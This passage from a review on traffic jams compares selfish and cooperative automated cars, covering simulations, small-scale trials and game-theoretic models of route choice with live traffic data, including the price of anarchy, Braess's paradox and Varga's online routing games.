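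Jam-absorption driving is cheap because it needs only one car and no signs, but it lacks convincing field tests. In a review, He and colleagues point out that Californian police already do something similar when a patrol car swerves across the lanes to slow fast traffic. A 2013 analysis they cover found that the method works only if traffic arrives at less than the road's capacity, which is often not the case at rush hour. CIRCLES used many more cars and tried to steady traffic continuously instead of removing one wave at a time. It therefore depends less on spotting a particular wave, but it needs enough equipped cars on the road every morning.

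### How much of the trial was central planning?

In the largest trial of this kind, the cars received target speeds from a server that used data from the whole stretch of road, so the trial did not test purely local control. This is close to the forecasting service Varga prefers, except that the Speed Planner chose a speed for the cars instead of only sending them a traffic forecast.

Hayat and colleagues' controller could also work without the server. In this local mode, it sets its target speed to the average recent speed of the car ahead, plus some extra speed to catch up when the gap is long. This resembles the self-contained controller on the Arizona ring. But their published results do not separate the two modes, so we can't tell from the 52% reduction whether the server was necessary.

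Simulations suggest that automated cars can achieve most of the benefit with only local information. Zhe Fu, one of the CIRCLES researchers, trained a controller with only local information to imitate one that had traffic data for the whole road. In ten simulated scenarios described by Jang and colleagues, the local controller saved an average of 14.5% of energy, compared with 16.6% for the fully informed one. In another simulation, of a California freeway with 10% automated cars, a learned controller used only its own car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. It cut average fuel use by 25% without reducing traffic flow.

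A single team programmed these cars to save fuel for everyone. So even a successful trial without the server would be weak evidence of how traffic would flow if each manufacturer programmed its cars for the comfort of its own passengers.

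## Selfish and cooperative vehicles compared

Varga blames jams on cars that adapt without cooperating, which combines three possible causes. The first is delay, because drivers see little beyond the car ahead and respond to it late. The second is self-interest, which means giving no weight to the cars behind. The third is lack of communication, because drivers can't tell one another what they are about to do. All three may have been present on the Japanese ring, so we can't tell from that jam which one mattered.

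Separating the causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Two results described earlier isolate delay. A quicker response kept ripples from growing in the optimal velocity model, and a faster low-level controller kept a Honda Civic from amplifying its leader's changes of speed. Neither change added communication or a more cooperative aim. Aims and communication are harder to vary on a real road, so most of the evidence on them comes from simulation.

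### Selfish cars that share their plans

*Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* (Shen, Dai and Huang, 2025) simulates cars on a 314-metre ring like the one in the Nagoya Dome. Six times a second, each car chooses its accelerations for the next 1.3 seconds to maximise a score. The score rises as the car approaches its ideal speed and falls as the risk of hitting the car ahead grows. It includes nothing about the cars behind.

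In one version, each car assumes that the others will hold their speed. In the other, the cars twice exchange their planned accelerations and revise their plans in response before acting. The score is the same in both versions.

The cars started evenly spaced, at 121 per kilometre or about 38 on the ring, and made small random errors. Without shared plans, a stop-and-go wave formed. Just before it formed, one car was reacting about a second late to the car ahead, and the gap between their bumpers shrank to about a metre. With shared plans, the two cars moved almost in unison, the gap stayed at about three metres, and no wave formed.

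Selfish cars could avoid jams by communicating. Each car received notice of braking before it happened, which removed the delay and prevented the wave. Radio-linked cruise control works for much the same reason.

The researchers then changed the aim so that each car maximised the total score of the whole fleet. In practice, each car also took account of the risk that the car behind would hit it. When the cars shared plans, this raised their average speed only a little more and made the method less robust. When they did not share plans, fleet-minded cars recovered from a disturbance slightly faster and much less harshly than selfish ones. The fleet-wide aim therefore helped mainly by partly making up for the lack of communication.

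Selfish drivers and cars could also make fewer waves without communicating by radio. Cars that could plan a changing acceleration, instead of a constant one, kept traffic flowing smoothly up to a much higher density. Simulated human drivers stopped making waves if they all aimed for a low enough speed. At 121 cars per kilometre, the best target speed that avoided waves was 3.5 metres per second for these drivers and 9 metres per second for the cars that shared plans.

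Shen and colleagues report that coordination roughly doubled average speed compared with simulated human driving. That gain also reflects better planning and an ideal speed that a traffic authority chose in advance. The result assumes that all cars are identical and equipped to exchange messages about 100 times a second.

### Sixteen miniature cars

For *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019) built 16 cars at 1:24 scale, for about $76 each, and drove them round a U-shaped track with two lanes, 16 and 17 metres long. Overhead cameras tracked the cars, and a computer ran a separate driving program for each. After 20 seconds, the researchers stopped one car and observed how the others responded for the rest of the 200-second run.

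Under the policy they call egocentric, a car changes lane if

$$\Delta a_c + p\,(\Delta a_n + \Delta a_o) > \Delta a_T.$$

Here $\Delta a_c$ is the acceleration the car would gain by changing lanes, and $\Delta a_n$ and $\Delta a_o$ are the changes in acceleration for the cars behind it in the new and old lanes. The threshold $\Delta a_T$ prevents pointless lane changes, and $p$ is a politeness factor between 0 and 1.

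Under the cooperative policy, a car that wants to change lane signals this to cars within two metres. Those cars act as if a virtual car were already in the new position, so the ones behind it slow down and the ones in front speed up to make room.

| Driving style | Egocentric (cars per second) | Cooperative (cars per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.245 | 0.330 | 35% |
| Aggressive | 0.277 | 0.393 | 42% |

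Up to five cars queued behind the stopped one with egocentric driving, while cars hardly stopped at all with cooperative driving. The aggressive cooperative figure is uncertain because its standard deviation, 0.211, was more than half the average.

This is not a direct test of selfishness, because the egocentric cars also considered their neighbours' losses. Their politeness factor was 0.5 in the normal style and 1 in the aggressive one, so the aggressive cars weighed their neighbours' losses as heavily as their own gains. Politeness can keep a car in a queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car would gain 0.45 metres per second squared by moving over and the car behind it in the new lane would lose 0.3. The normal threshold is 0.4. A car with no politeness would move, but one with a factor of 0.5 would subtract half the other car's loss, leaving 0.30, and stay where it is.

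The cooperative cars also had advance notice of one another's lane changes. They could cut in more closely too, because Hyldmar and colleagues let a lane change force the car behind to brake harder. The experiment is therefore evidence that communication helps, though some of the gain may be due to the looser braking limit. It provides little evidence about phantom jams, since the queue formed behind an obstacle.

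### Learning to drive for oneself or for everyone

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several simulated vehicles learn at the same time on the same road. Because researchers write the reward, they can easily give one group a selfish aim and another a shared one. The learned controller in the Tennessee trial had a mostly shared aim, since its reward counted the fuel used by 24 cars behind it.

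Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, tested different mixtures of selfish and shared rewards at a simulated merge. Each hour, 2,000 cars approached on a single-lane main road and 200 on a ramp. One in ten cars on the main road was automated, and the cars could not communicate by radio. The selfish part of the reward penalized each automated car for every moment it spent on the road. The shared part rewarded it according to the average speed of all cars. Some versions added a bonus for leaving the road at the far end.

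| Reward for each automated car | Exit bonus | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | – | 1,558 |
| Own delay only | No | 1,750 |
| Own delay only | Yes | 1,772 |
| 80% own delay, 20% everyone's speed | Yes | 1,797 |
| Half and half | Yes | 1,750 |
| Everyone's speed only | Yes | 1,745 |
| Everyone's speed only | No | 271 |

Purely selfish automated cars let 12% more traffic through than human drivers did. Adding a small shared part raised the flow by another 1.4%.

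The worst jam came from cars with a purely shared aim. An automated car earned the reward for as long as it stayed on the road, so it learned to stop and let the merging cars pass at full speed. A poorly chosen reward caused a similar problem with a controller that directed several automated cars at once. When the reward was average speed, that speed rose from 7.3 to 19.3 metres per second, but the number of cars leaving fell by 11% because the controlled cars were keeping new traffic out.

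In this experiment, giving the cars more information raised the flow more than adding a shared part to their reward. In the version with the most information, each car also received its distance to the junction, the position and speed of the next merging car, and the average speed of traffic up to the junction. With a reward that was 90% selfish, this raised the flow from 1,611 to 1,791 cars an hour, about seven times the gain from adding a shared part. But some of these extra inputs had no effect or did harm on their own, and one car's sensors would not normally pick up the average traffic speed up to the junction. Cui and colleagues also picked the best of three training runs each time and report that results varied a lot during training, so differences of a percent or two are weak evidence.

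Other researchers are warier of selfish rewards. In *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a program that advises a human driver on a ring road what speed to keep. They argue that an earlier version, rewarded only for that driver's speed, learns to tailgate unless its recommended speeds are capped. Their replacement rewards high speeds and short headways for all the cars. It did better in simulation and in a driving simulator with 16 people, but they also made the advice smoother and modelled how drivers respond to it, so the improvement can't be credited to the new reward alone.

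Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) studied lane choice in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, using a simulated three-lane ring shared by automated cars and human drivers. Each automated car earned a reward for its own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. Automated cars made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the traffic. They had no instructions to cooperate, but over time they bunched together in the left and middle lanes while human drivers moved to the right.

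The bunching saved space because automated cars were assumed to follow each other more closely than they followed human drivers. An automated car kept a time gap of at least 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human, while human drivers kept 1.5 seconds behind anyone. If four automated and four human-driven cars alternate round a loop, the eight gaps add up to 11 seconds. If each kind travels together, the gaps add up to 10.25 seconds, leaving room for more cars.

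The highest flow rose by 90 to 130 cars an hour in each lane. Chen and colleagues estimated that human drivers received 65% of the benefit. In some cases the automated cars were up to 4% slower than without the learned lane changes, which the researchers considered acceptable. The study did not cover heavily congested traffic, and the cars followed one another by a fixed rule, so it shows that selfish cars can use a road better but not whether they cause traffic waves.

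### Cars that only want to keep their options open

A more direct counterexample to Varga's claim is Papala, Polani and Tiomkin (2024), in *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation*. They took the Nagel-Schreckenberg model and replaced up to 70% of the drivers with cars that try to maximise their "empowerment". This measures how much a car's own choices can affect where it ends up:

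$$\mathcal{E}^n(s) = \max_{p(a^n \mid s)} I(S_{t+n}; A^n \mid s).$$

The formula gives the maximum information, in bits, that the next $n$ actions can carry about the car's situation $n$ steps after state $s$. Eight plans would give 3 bits if each led with certainty to a different outcome. A car stuck behind a stationary one can only stay where it is, which gives 0 bits. The car has information only about the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed, and how ordinary drivers tend to behave. It has no radio, and its objective covers only its own situation.

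Jams shrank, and the average time that cars spent stationary fell by as much as 85%. Above the density at which traffic normally starts to jam, flow rose by up to about 27% when ordinary drivers slowed at random one time in five, and by up to 58% when they did so half the time. In light traffic, flow dropped slightly because the cars left themselves room to react.

The result shows that cars adapting for themselves without communication need not make jams worse. But the empowered cars also skip the rule that makes ordinary drivers slow at random, and without random slowing this model produces no spontaneous jams. By a rough calculation, skipping that rule could explain most of the increase in how fast cars leave a queue. An ordinary driver at the front of a queue who hesitates half the time takes two steps on average to pull away, and a car that never hesitates takes one. If 70% of cars never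 hesitate, the average falls to 1.3 steps, so cars leave the queue 54% faster, close to the 58% in the simulation. For the steadier drivers, the same calculation gives 16%, against 27% in the simulation.

Papala and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the cars not braking needlessly at low speed. A comparison with cars that drove without random slowing would show how much the cars' aim adds.

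### Which cause the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that delayed responses cause the jams that arise from car-following, along with erratic braking in the Nagel-Schreckenberg model. Self-interest is not enough to cause these jams, since selfish cars avoided waves once they had information about what the cars ahead were about to do. Nor is it necessary, because simulated drivers with no aims also jam readily. Lack of communication matters mostly because cars then get information late. Communication is not always needed, though, since the automated car in the third Arizona run calmed the traffic on its ring using only on-board measurements.

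This conclusion rests heavily on simulations. None of these experiments compared selfish and cooperative full-size cars on a road while keeping everything else the same. The conclusion also applies less well where one driver can gain at another's expense, as when cutting into a lane. It does not apply to route choice, where *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) found that everyone's trips were shorter when automated cars were rewarded for their effect on others than when they were selfish.

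### Does a car that smooths traffic pay for it?

Self-interest may determine whether anyone tries to stop the waves, even if it doesn't cause them. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good overall result. They simulated the Nagoya ring with drivers whose behaviour they fitted to the 2001 experiment, and let a traffic authority set the ideal speed of one automated car.

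With 30 cars on the ring, the best setting was about 6.3 metres per second, well below the 10.5 that a typical driver wants. Just above 6.3, the jam came back abruptly, much as it did in Arizona when the set speed was slightly too high. The best settings raised average speed by 5.6% with 36 cars and by 20.5% with 28. They also narrowed the speed difference between the fastest and slowest cars by 54% to 82%.

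The automated car gains as much from this as the other cars do. Nobody can overtake on a single-lane ring, so over many laps all the cars have the same average speed. A selfish driver who understood the traffic and cared only about average speed would therefore pick the same setting as the authority.

On a motorway, other cars can move into the gap that the smoothing car leaves, and most of the benefit goes to the cars behind. The following numbers, in cents per trip, are invented to show how this changes the incentive.

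| | Single lane, no overtaking | Busy road with several lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel the smoothing car saves | +4 | +4 |
| Time it loses | −1 | −6 |
| **Net result for its driver** | **+3** | **−2** |
| Fuel that ten cars behind save | +10 | +10 |
| **Net result for all eleven** | **+13** | **+8** |

In the first case, a selfish driver smooths the traffic and everyone benefits. In the second, smoothing still produces a net gain of 8 cents, but the driver who does it loses 2 cents. If the ten drivers behind paid that driver a total of 3 cents, all eleven could gain, but they have no practical way to pay.

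Ownership also affects whether smoothing saves money. The private owner of a single car always loses by it, but a company with many cars can gain. Suppose the company owns a share $f$ of the cars on the road, mixed at random with the rest, and pays for their fuel. Smoothing with one of its cars costs it 2 cents and saves it $10f$ cents on its cars behind. The company therefore saves money once it owns more than a fifth of the cars, even if it ignores the savings to other owners.

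Shen and colleagues suggest three ways to put their scheme into practice. The authority could control enough automated cars directly, recommend a speed to drivers using adaptive cruise control, or impose a speed advisory on all traffic. They call drivers' willingness to follow the recommendation "unproven". The advisory for all traffic gave the largest improvement in their simulations. It also avoids the problem in the right-hand column of the table, because no driver has to slow down alone.

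It is unclear how often real roads resemble that column. Ji and colleagues estimated that the smoothed car on Interstate 24 would save fuel and still arrive on time, so its driver would gain. They did not account for poor foresight or cars cutting in, which could turn the gain into a loss.

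## Route choice on live traffic information

Quicker reactions can prevent waves in a line of cars, but they do nothing about jams that form because everyone picks the same road.

Suppose two roads lead into a city. Each takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 10 cars on it, and 100 cars set out in each interval. If 50 cars take each road, everyone arrives after 15 minutes. But if all the drivers follow the latest traffic report and it shows road A to be slightly quicker, all 100 take A and need 20 minutes, while B is empty and would have taken 10. The next report shows B to be quicker, so the next 100 cars all take B and also need 20 minutes. Traffic keeps swinging from one road to the other, although every report was accurate when it came out.

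The loss depends on how many drivers follow the report. If a share $s$ follow it and the rest split evenly, the recommended road takes $15 + 5s$ minutes, the other takes $15 - 5s$, and the average trip takes $15 + 5s^2$. With one follower in five, the roads take 16 and 14 minutes, and the average is only 0.2 minutes above the ideal. But the followers all take the slower road and spend 16 minutes, while the drivers who ignore the report average 15.

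### Traffic messages that arrive late

Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000), in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*, simulated drivers choosing routes with live traffic information. They found that the information made traffic less stable and lowered overall performance, although it should have helped to spread the cars. *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2009) describes the set-up, which many later studies reused. At each time step, a new car reaches the entrance to two equally long roads, where cars follow the Nagel-Schreckenberg model. Some drivers pick a road at random. The others check a board showing how long the last car to finish each road took, and choose the quicker road.

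Davis (2009) found in *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* that travel times on the two roads rose and fell in turn and never settled. The board shows the travel time of the last car to finish each road, so it is always out of date by the length of a trip. If that car took 20 minutes, its time reflects the traffic it met on the way but not the cars that entered behind it.

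A forecast can remove some of this delay. Dong and colleagues compared four kinds of board, with half the drivers following them. Flow oscillated when the board showed past travel times, current average speeds or a measure of how tightly the cars were bunched. Flow was steadier and higher when the board showed a simulated forecast for 60 steps ahead. However, with the forecast, each road held about 780 cars instead of about 290, and the average speed was the lowest of the four, so each trip took longer.

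Davis tested a less symmetrical case, a two-lane freeway with a stalled car in the right lane and a slower bypass around it. When drivers took whichever route was currently quicker, the freeway's travel time rose and fell about every 1,000 seconds, roughly the time the queue behind the stalled car took to clear. The freeway's travel time could not settle at the bypass's because it jumped from below that value to above it once the flow passed about 455 cars an hour in each lane, with no stable state between free and congested flow.

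He then simulated a control system that sent cars to the bypass whenever the freeway held more than a set number. With a limit of 25 cars, the queue cleared and the freeway trip averaged 111 seconds. With a limit of 30, the queue persisted and the trip averaged 120 seconds, no better than the bypass. He also simulated advice based on predicted travel times, calculated from the number of cars on the freeway as each driver set off. This too stopped the swings, and it made travel times on the two routes nearly equal.

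The outcome depends on how strongly drivers respond as well as how old the information is. In the example of the two equal roads, 10 cars too many on A make it 2 minutes slower than B. If 8 cars change road for each minute of difference, 16 cars move and B then has 6 too many, so the imbalance shrinks each time. If 12 cars change for each minute, 24 move and B has 14 too many, so the imbalance grows until every driver is switching back and forth. *Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* describes a similar threshold for delay, beyond which oscillations grow and cause congestion. It suggests averaging the data over a longer period and having fewer drivers follow the recommendations.

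Small differences between drivers may not stop traffic from oscillating between routes. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, the simulation randomly distorted travel times by up to 30% for each trip when choosing its new route. Traffic could still oscillate when the difference between two routes was larger than that. When the oscillation became clearly visible, the researchers discarded the latest routes and let a smaller share of trips change.

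### Eighteen people and two roads

People in a laboratory did not swing all together, but they didn't settle either. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions with 18 players each, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. In each of 200 rounds, every player chose a main road or a side road. With $n_M$ players on the main road and $n_S$ on the side road, the travel times were

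$$t_M = 6 + 2n_M, \qquad t_S = 12 + 3n_S.$$

Each player earned 40 minus their travel time, in units worth 0.015 Deutschmarks. With 12 players on the main road and 6 on the side road, the travel time is 30 on both roads and everyone earns 10. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching. It is also almost optimal, since the best split, with 11 on the main road and 7 on the side road, raises the group's total earnings only from 180 to 181.

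In half the sessions, players learned only their own travel time after each round. In the others, they also learned the travel time on the road they had not taken.

| Average per round | Own road only | Both roads |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Players who changed road | 4.82 | 4.27 |

The average number of drivers on the side road was almost exactly the equilibrium number, but the number kept fluctuating until the end of every session. Extra information reduced the fluctuations only slightly. Selten and colleagues suggest that players who saw only one road had to try the other now and then to check the traffic there.

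A likely reason the game never settled is that the players had no way to agree on who should take the side road. Any 6 of the 18 could take it, so there were 18,564 possible equilibria, all paying the same. The players who changed roads most often tended to earn the least.

The fluctuations made trips only slightly longer. When $6 + d$ players take the side road, total travel time is $540 - 6d + 5d^2$, so the fluctuations in the table add 0.8 to 0.9 to an average trip of 30, or about 3%. If all 18 players had switched roads together, as in the opening example, trips would have taken 42 on the main road and 66 on the side road.

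Differences between the players help to explain why they did better than that. Selten and colleagues classed 44% of them as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a bad result. Another 14% tended to change roads after a good result, presumably because they expected others to crowd onto the road they had just used. The rest fell in between. Thousands of cars running the same routing program would not differ in this way unless someone programmed them to.

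Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, repeated the experiment with more rounds and more kinds of feedback to find out why people kept changing routes and how to stop them. Selten and colleagues also reproduced their main results with simulated players who all started out the same and learned by a simple form of reinforcement learning, becoming more likely to repeat choices that had worked well. Fluctuations can therefore persist without human impatience.

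### What selfish routing costs at equilibrium

Even when drivers' route choices settle, the average trip may take longer than it has to. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half of the drivers took the first road instead, their trips would still take 60 minutes, but the other half would need only 30, and the average would fall to 45.

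The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the lowest possible total travel time. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow.

Real delays rise more steeply as a road fills up. Traffic engineers commonly use a formula in which the delay grows with the fourth power of the flow. If the second road took 60 minutes times the fourth power of its share of drivers, the best arrangement would put about 67% of drivers on it, for an average of 28 minutes. Selfish drivers would still all take it and need 60 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be 2.15.

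The 4/3 bound also applies only to equilibrium. In the opening example, the equilibrium is the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1, but drivers lose five minutes because they never reach it. Without the fixed 10 minutes, the trip would take 5 minutes with an even split and 10 minutes if all drivers switched routes together, which is twice the optimum even though delays rise linearly.

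Adding a road can make the equilibrium worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In the network in *Exploring the Braess Paradox*, drivers travel from O to D through either A or B. Each route has one congestible road, which takes one minute per 100 cars, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The congestible road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. With 4,000 drivers, half take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

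Now someone builds a link from A to B that takes no time to drive, so drivers can use both congestible roads and skip the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a congestible road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road, so everyone uses the link and needs 80 minutes. Closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes, but a driver who avoided it alone would need 85 minutes. With these road times, the link lengthens trips when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers and shortens them when there are fewer than 3,000.

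Automated cars could have a similar effect by increasing road capacity. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, assume that these cars can follow one another more closely than human drivers do. In their formula, a road that carries 2,000 human-driven or 4,000 automated cars an hour carries about 2,670 of an even mix. They replaced some human drivers with automated cars that also chose routes selfishly, keeping the total number of cars the same. If all trips share one start and one destination, and every road gains capacity in the same proportion, total delay never rises. If some roads gain proportionally more than others, total delay can rise. Like the new link in Braess's network, the extra capacity then draws cars onto a route that is quicker for each of them but slows traffic overall.

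A toll would solve the problem in the two-road example. If the toll on the congestible road were worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, half the drivers would choose the other road. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, note that such pricing works in theory and in practice, but that democratic societies have repeatedly rejected it because drivers see it as unfair or unnecessary.

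### Cars that enter one after another

Varga's online routing game models cars that choose routes from live data as they enter the network. Unlike the price of anarchy, it does not assume that traffic is already at equilibrium. Each trip depends on cars already on the road, cars entering at the same moment and cars that have not yet set out.

In the model in Varga's (2015) *Paradox Phenomena in Autonomously Self-Adapting Navigation*, each road has a fixed travel time plus a delay that depends on how many cars are entering it. Cars can't overtake. They learn a road's current delay only when a car leaves it and reports its time, and the other cars reduce that figure as the report gets older. Every car takes the route with the shortest reported time, which Varga considers typical of navigation software.

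Under these rules he proved that traffic may fluctuate and that live data can leave drivers worse off. His example has two parallel roads that meet at a junction and continue as one shared road. With times invented here to fit his conditions, the first road takes 10 minutes when clear and 14 when busy, and the second always takes 12.

Without live data, all the cars take the first road because it is the quickest when empty, and they reach the junction at the same rate as they set out. With live data, drivers switch to the second road, which takes 12 minutes, once the first is reported to take 14. A car that entered the first road at 8:00 and a car that entered the second at 8:02 then both reach the junction at 8:14. For a while, the road they share after the junction receives more cars per minute than ever entered the network, and traffic on it slows down. The driver who left at 8:00 still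 spends 14 minutes on the first road and now has a slower second half. Varga calls this single flow intensification.

These proofs concern the worst case, so the average driver might still gain from live data. Real drivers also choose less uniformly than Varga's cars, which all always apply the same rule. The model is therefore a poor description of today's traffic but a reasonable one of a large fleet running the same software.

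Removing the second road in Varga's example would remove the fluctuation, so he advises road builders to avoid such parallel roads where cars navigate by live data. That seems to go too far, because parallel roads are useful when one is blocked, and changing how the software responds to reports would be less drastic than leaving out a road.

### Repeated trips and regret

The usual reply to this pessimism is that drivers who repeat their trips and learn from them provably reach an equilibrium, as Varga acknowledges. They also reach one if each driver minimises regret.

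Regret is the difference between a driver's average travel time and the average on the route that was best in hindsight. In the opening example, a driver who follows every report takes 20 minutes each time. A driver who always stayed on A would have taken 20 minutes when the crowd was there and about 10 when it was on B, or about 15 on average, so the first driver's regret is about 5 minutes. Drivers who try to minimise regret would notice this and stop following the reports, so the crowd could not keep swinging between the two routes.

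Varga argues that these results don't apply to autonomous cars because the cars choose routes individually and not as a flow, enter a network that keeps changing, and will decide from live data instead of experience.

His last reason depends on how designers build navigation programs, and they could build them differently. A program can store past trips as easily as it can read a traffic feed, and most commutes repeat. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess’ Paradox* (2020) reports simulations of a Braess network in which drivers who relied on their own past trips reached an equilibrium at all four of the traffic conditions tested. Drivers who used public forecasts reached a stable equilibrium at low densities but oscillated around it at higher ones.

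The convergence proofs are of little help on a morning when a crash blocks a road, which is when live data is most useful and past experience least. Varga (2019), in *Dynamic Global Behaviour of Online Routing Games*, states that it isn't known whether online routing games converge to the equilibrium. Learning methods that also use predictions might help. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a method for games whose conditions change over time, proves that it does about as well as in an unchanging game as long as the prediction errors are bounded, and tests it in a traffic routing experiment. Keeping the errors bounded would be difficult on a road, because the predictions would have to include what all the other cars are about to do.

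### Telling others where you are going

Cars could supply that information themselves. Wahle and colleagues already advised basing forecasts on the routes that drivers announce, and Varga's preferred forecasting service would work this way. Varga points out that Google Maps and Waze have their users' intended routes and could in theory provide such a service.

In the opening example, this splits the 100 cars evenly if they choose one at a time, because each car sees how many others have already picked A or B and takes the emptier road. If they choose in groups of 20, the members of a group can't see one another's choices and all pick the same road. The cars then split 60 to 40, with trips of 16 and 14 minutes. If all 100 choose at once, the forecast shows two empty roads and doesn't help them choose.

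Varga proved that this weakness can make forecasts harmful. In his example, two streams of cars start from different places and meet at a junction, where they can take either of two roads to the same destination. The wide road takes $10 + x$ units of time and the narrow one $10.5 + 10x$, where $x$ is the flow entering the road. Each stream has a flow of 1 and takes one unit of time to reach the junction, so each trip takes 13 if both use the wide road. When the forecast for the wide road rises above the forecast for the narrow one, cars from both streams switch at the same moment, because neither stream's forecast includes the other's decision. Travel time on the narrow road rises ten times as fast with traffic, so the cars end up worse off. If both streams switched completely, each trip would take 31.5.

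Staggering the decisions would help, but someone would have to decide who chooses first. A car could also wait a short, random time and check the forecast again before choosing. In a large city, though, many cars set out every second, and a forecast takes time to compute and send.

The forecast is accurate only if cars report their real plans. Suppose a taxi company sends its 10 cars along A but reports 40. The other 90 drivers balance the totals in the forecast, so 25 of them take A and 65 take B. In reality, 35 cars are on A and 65 on B. The company's cars need 13.5 minutes and drivers on B need 16.5, while honest reports would have given everyone 15. Varga proposes that manufacturers certify that the software reports truthfully and that nobody can modify it. Certification would have to cover cars from every manufacturer, and also phones, which drivers can replace.

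*Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (Wang, Peeta and Wang, 2021) proposes payments instead. Cars approaching a junction send roadside units their destinations and how much they value their time. The units calculate the best split of traffic for the local area and assign each car a route. Drivers given better routes pay those given worse ones, so the scheme needs no outside money. In the example of the 60-minute road, each driver with a 30-minute trip could pay a driver on the slow road the value of 15 minutes. Both would then be as well off as with a 45-minute trip, compared with 60 minutes when drivers choose routes selfishly.

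The payments are meant to give drivers a reason to be honest about how much of a hurry they are in, since a driver who exaggerates may have to pay more. Wang and colleagues prove that honesty benefits drivers on average, but only under certain conditions. Their scheme also assumes that every car on the road is connected and automated.

### Cars that learn their routes

An autonomous car could learn which routes to take by trying them and being rewarded for shorter trips, rather than following a fixed rule. Rafał Kucharski's group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has simulated this in several studies. The group's position paper, *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025), argues that even in trivial networks, many cars learning routes at the same time will either destabilise traffic without finding a good solution or take so long to learn that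 traffic suffers in the meantime.

Learning is difficult because each car's result depends on what the others are trying. A car that finds road B quick on Monday may find it slow on Tuesday because other cars also learned on Monday that it was quick. Learning could also be slow. If a program needed 1,000 trips to learn a commute, a car that made the trip once each working day would need about four years. Learning in a simulator first would avoid this delay, but only if the simulated drivers behaved like real ones.

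The position paper also shows that drivers can all settle on the longer of two routes. Its simulation of 22 human drivers has one equilibrium in which they all use the shorter route and another in which they all use the longer one. The second can be stable only if a driver who switches alone is worse off, for example because they have to give way to traffic on the other road. Cars that learn individually could get stuck on the longer route in the same way, because the shorter one would be slower for any car that tried it alone.

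*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) examines how learning cars affect the people around them. Its simulation starts with only human drivers, each seeking the shortest trip without outside guidance, and then adds automated cars. It raises the possibility that human drivers' trips will get longer. The group's simulation software, described in *RouteRL* (2025), is meant to test such effects. It combines models of human drivers, who also adapt, with learning automated cars that act alone or as a fleet, and reports travel times, mileage and congestion. The paper also raises the question of whether a fleet could exploit human drivers.

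Automated cars that each choose the quickest road can shorten some people's trips and lengthen others'. Suppose that, out of habit, 60 of the 100 drivers in the opening example take A and 40 take B, so the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. If automated cars replace 18 of the drivers on A and 12 of those on B, enough of these cars will take B to even out the two roads at 15 minutes each. The average trip gets 0.2 minutes shorter. The 42 people still driving on A save a minute, but the 28 on B lose a minute because the automated cars have added traffic to their road.

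Other simulations are less favourable to selfish cars, including the 2026 study of social awareness mentioned earlier, which rewarded automated cars for their effect on others. Brown and Das doubt that manufacturers will program cars this way, citing observations that cars with self-driving features often choose routes as selfishly as people do. They propose a system that decides, at each junction, whether the human driver, the driver-assistance system, a remote operator or the self-driving system should choose the next road. All four choose selfishly but have different information about traffic, and the system learns which tends to make choices that suit the whole network. In their simulations on real road networks, this consistently reduced congestion, especially when traffic was heavy. Drivers seem unlikely to accept it, since the system could hand over control of the car to shorten someone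 else's trip.

### Evidence from real trips

Real roads have provided much less evidence than simulations. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses data on the daily trips of thousands of students in Singapore, including their routes and whether they went by car or public transport. Its estimate of the price of anarchy is 1.11 to 1.22, meaning that total travel time was 11% to 22% higher than under the best possible arrangement. Most students took much the same trip every day, and few could have saved much time by switching to another route.

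These results fit the theory of repeated play well. They are weaker evidence about live traffic data, because a student who goes to the same school every morning hardly needs it. The total also depends on the researchers' estimate of the best possible arrangement, which nobody has observed.

Drivers who follow navigation apps are the closest real equivalent to Varga's cars, since many of them receive similar advice from the same few companies. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* cites GPS data suggesting that these apps have made travel time the most important factor in people's choice of route. If so, drivers now behave more like the selfish ones in the models, but the data do not show that traffic swings between roads as a result. The companies that run the apps could check this by comparing how traffic divides between pairs of parallel roads when many drivers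 follow the app and when few do.

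## Driverless taxis on public streets

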